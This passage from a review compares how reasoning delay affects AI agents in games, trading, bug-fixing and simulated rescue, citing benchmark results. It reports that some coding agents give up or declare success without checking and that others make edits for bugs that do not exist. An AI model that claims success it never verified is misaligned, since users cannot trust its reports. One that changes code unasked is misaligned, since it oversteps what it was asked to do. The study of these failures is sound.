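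One game of Snake shows why this helps. The fast model on its own went for the nearest food and was trapped three moves later. The slow model detected the trap but was still analysing a position from two moves earlier. AgileThinker combined the slow model's warning with the current position and went for safer food.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the slow model's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when the time per move shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. When the games became harder instead, the fast model dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 and AgileThinker from 0.88 to 0.50. The pattern was the same in a test that used real time instead of a token count:

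| Game | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing traffic) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Overcooked (cooking with a partner) | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker runs both models, so it uses more computing power than either one alone. Its "real time" games also moved very slowly. Each changed only once every six minutes, about as long as the models' provider took to generate 8,000 tokens.

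Cutting off the slow model's reasoning at a hard limit didn't work. The slow model, R1, scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the fast model, because it usually hadn't chosen a move when it reached the limit. A limit on thinking time is useful only if the model has a usable answer by then. Schneider and colleagues' model was trained with its limit, which probably explains why it did better.

Schneider and colleagues also tried AgileThinker with their small model, and it earned an average of only 18% of the possible reward on new tasks. That doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' result, because the clock allowed 50 to 400 tokens per change instead of thousands, which left the fast half of the system very little room to read a plan and respond.

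### Trading some accuracy for speed

A designer who can run only one model has to choose how large it should be. Larger models usually make better decisions but take longer. Storing a model's numbers less precisely makes it faster but causes more mistakes. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied both size and precision in two tests.

The first was a stock-trading simulation in which faster agents got better prices. The best result came from the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, after the researchers reduced the precision of a fifth of its layers. A model half that size answered faster but lost money.

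| Model | Response time | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, full precision | 1,302 ms | +17.20% |
| 14 billion, reduced precision | 801 ms | +23.14% |
| 14 billion, a fifth of layers reduced further | 713 ms | +26.52% |
| 7 billion, reduced precision | 394 ms | −12.94% |

Cutting the 14-billion-parameter model's latency further, to 623 milliseconds, halved its return, and at 558 milliseconds the model was useless. Speeding up an agent that makes bad trades can also make it lose money sooner.

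The second test was the fighting game Street Fighter, where a smaller model did best. A model with 3 billion parameters earned the top rating with a response time of 195 milliseconds, while one with 1.5 billion answered in 142 milliseconds and did worse. The game accepts only about one action every 200 milliseconds, so answering faster than that gave no advantage and made the decisions worse.

The two tests show convincingly that the right speed depends on the task, but the size of the gains is less certain. The trading test covered two stocks on one day, and a formula set the reward for speed. The 26% daily return also suggests that the simulated market was much easier than a real one. In Street Fighter, the best setting raised the win rate from 72.5% to 80%, which is only three more wins in 40 matches. Kang and colleagues also chose the best setting using the same tests they used to report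 its results.

### Overthinking without a clock

Too much reasoning can also cause trouble when nothing changes while an agent thinks. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents fixing real software bugs. The agents could take any amount of time, and the code stayed the same until they acted. They report analysing 4,018 runs in their summary and 3,908 in their results, from 19 models that were current in early 2025.

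They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback by running the code. It took three forms:

- **Analysis paralysis.** The agent writes one plan after another and hardly carries any of them out.
- **Rogue actions.** After an error, the agent issues several commands at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- **Premature disengagement.** The agent gives up or declares success without checking.

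Cuadron and colleagues count both paralysis and rogue actions as overthinking because in both cases the agent relies on its own predictions of what will happen. With rogue actions, this leads the agent to act too much and too soon.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated each run from 0 to 10 without learning whether the fix had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their average scores ranked the models in much the same order as Claude's. Some of the scoring instructions are odd. For example, an agent that keeps repeating the same failed fix gets a 0, the best score, because it waits for feedback each time.

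Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the share of bugs fixed of about 8 percentage points among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points among other models. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average, and the others scored 2.2.

The score doesn't measure reasoning length, though. OpenAI's o1 model scored 2.77 at low reasoning effort and 2.43 at high effort, so it "overthought" slightly less when it reasoned more. It also fixed more bugs at high effort. The study is therefore poor evidence that shorter reasoning would help.

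Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 several times at low effort and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score.

| Method | Bugs fixed | Price of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scoring of two attempts, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scoring of three attempts, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One attempt, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Two attempts came close to the high-effort result at 43% lower cost, and three slightly exceeded it. The prices appear to leave out the cost of scoring. With a fourth attempt, the share of bugs fixed slipped to 29.3%. A perfect judge choosing among three attempts would have reached 38%, so choosing by score achieved just over half of the possible gain.

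The method works as a filter, but it doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures. An agent that gives up early gets a high overthinking score and hasn't fixed the bug, so rejecting such runs would raise the success rate even if long planning did no harm. Overthinking and failure may also share a cause, such as a weak model or a hard bug. Smaller models did have higher scores in the study.

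o1 fixed 29.1% of bugs when it wrote commands as text and 47.7% when it could call its tools through a built-in interface. Its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 with the same change. On another benchmark, the change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface explains the whole improvement. Still, some of o1's apparent bad judgement may have been trouble with the command format.

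### Newer models

Later studies still find agents that reason too much, but also some that reason too little. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) tested an agent on mathematics problems and general research questions. Excessive reasoning made the agent slower and more expensive without a matching gain in results, while insufficient reasoning was consistently associated with wrong or incomplete answers. The subtitle of *Termination Lag* (November 2026), "Coding Agents Solve Early but Stop Late", suggests that late stopping remains a problem.

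Other coding agents act when they should do nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on reports of bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a larger effect, and the study concludes that agents need to be told they may make no change. More reasoning time won't prevent these unnecessary edits if the model never considers leaving the code alone.

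### From games to physical systems

The closest of these tests to a physical system is a simulated rescue in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025). An agent has to carry valuable objects out of the way of a fire, a flood or strong wind. In the first test, the simulation froze while the agent was thinking, and in the second it kept running. In the fire, GPT-5 saved 73% of the objects' value with the simulation frozen and 35% with it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 77% to 10%. A simple program that followed fixed rules saved almost the same share in both tests, 33% and 35%.

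GPT-5 averaged four seconds per decision, even at its lowest reasoning effort, and managed about nine actions per rescue, compared with the simple program's 26. In one example, it kept switching which object it was going to fetch and saved nothing. This is much like Howard's robot that switches between two equally good routes, and here the delay does come from reconsidering.

Zheng and colleagues got their best results from an agent that also combined fast action with slower reasoning. One language model listed objects to fetch, which the agent followed without stopping, while another reviewed the agent's actions in the background. If the scene had changed too much since the list was made, the software discarded it and requested a new one. This agent saved an average of 44% of the value across the three hazards, compared with 25% for the best ordinary language model, GPT-3.5. Part of the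 improvement came from training on 1,000 examples produced by GPT-5. That training alone raised GPT-3.5 to 35%.

None of these studies used a physical robot, but the basic problem will carry over to physical systems, because a car keeps moving while its computer calculates. At 43 mph, the speed of Uber's test car when its one-second wait began, a car travels about 10 metres in the half-second Jev takes to answer and about 365 metres in GPT-6.1-sol's 19 seconds. A model that slow could help plan a route, but a much faster system has to control the brakes.

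The scores are weak evidence of how a real machine would perform. RealtimeBench gives every model an accurate text description of the game, so it leaves out the time and mistakes of interpreting camera images. Schneider and colleagues measured time in tokens, and the same number of tokens takes longer on a slower computer. Their agents chose from a handful of moves on a small grid, whereas a robot must control continuous movements.

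The training methods also work only in simulation. GPT-6.1-sol could return to the moment before a crash and try again, and Schneider and colleagues could slow the traffic until their model had learned to cross. A robot could practise in a simulator first, but the value of what it learned would depend on how accurate the simulator was.

Games also allow failures that would be unacceptable elsewhere. RealtimeBench scores a model by the furthest point it reaches, even if it fails immediately afterwards. By that measure, a delivery robot that covered most of its route and then hit someone would get a nearly perfect score.
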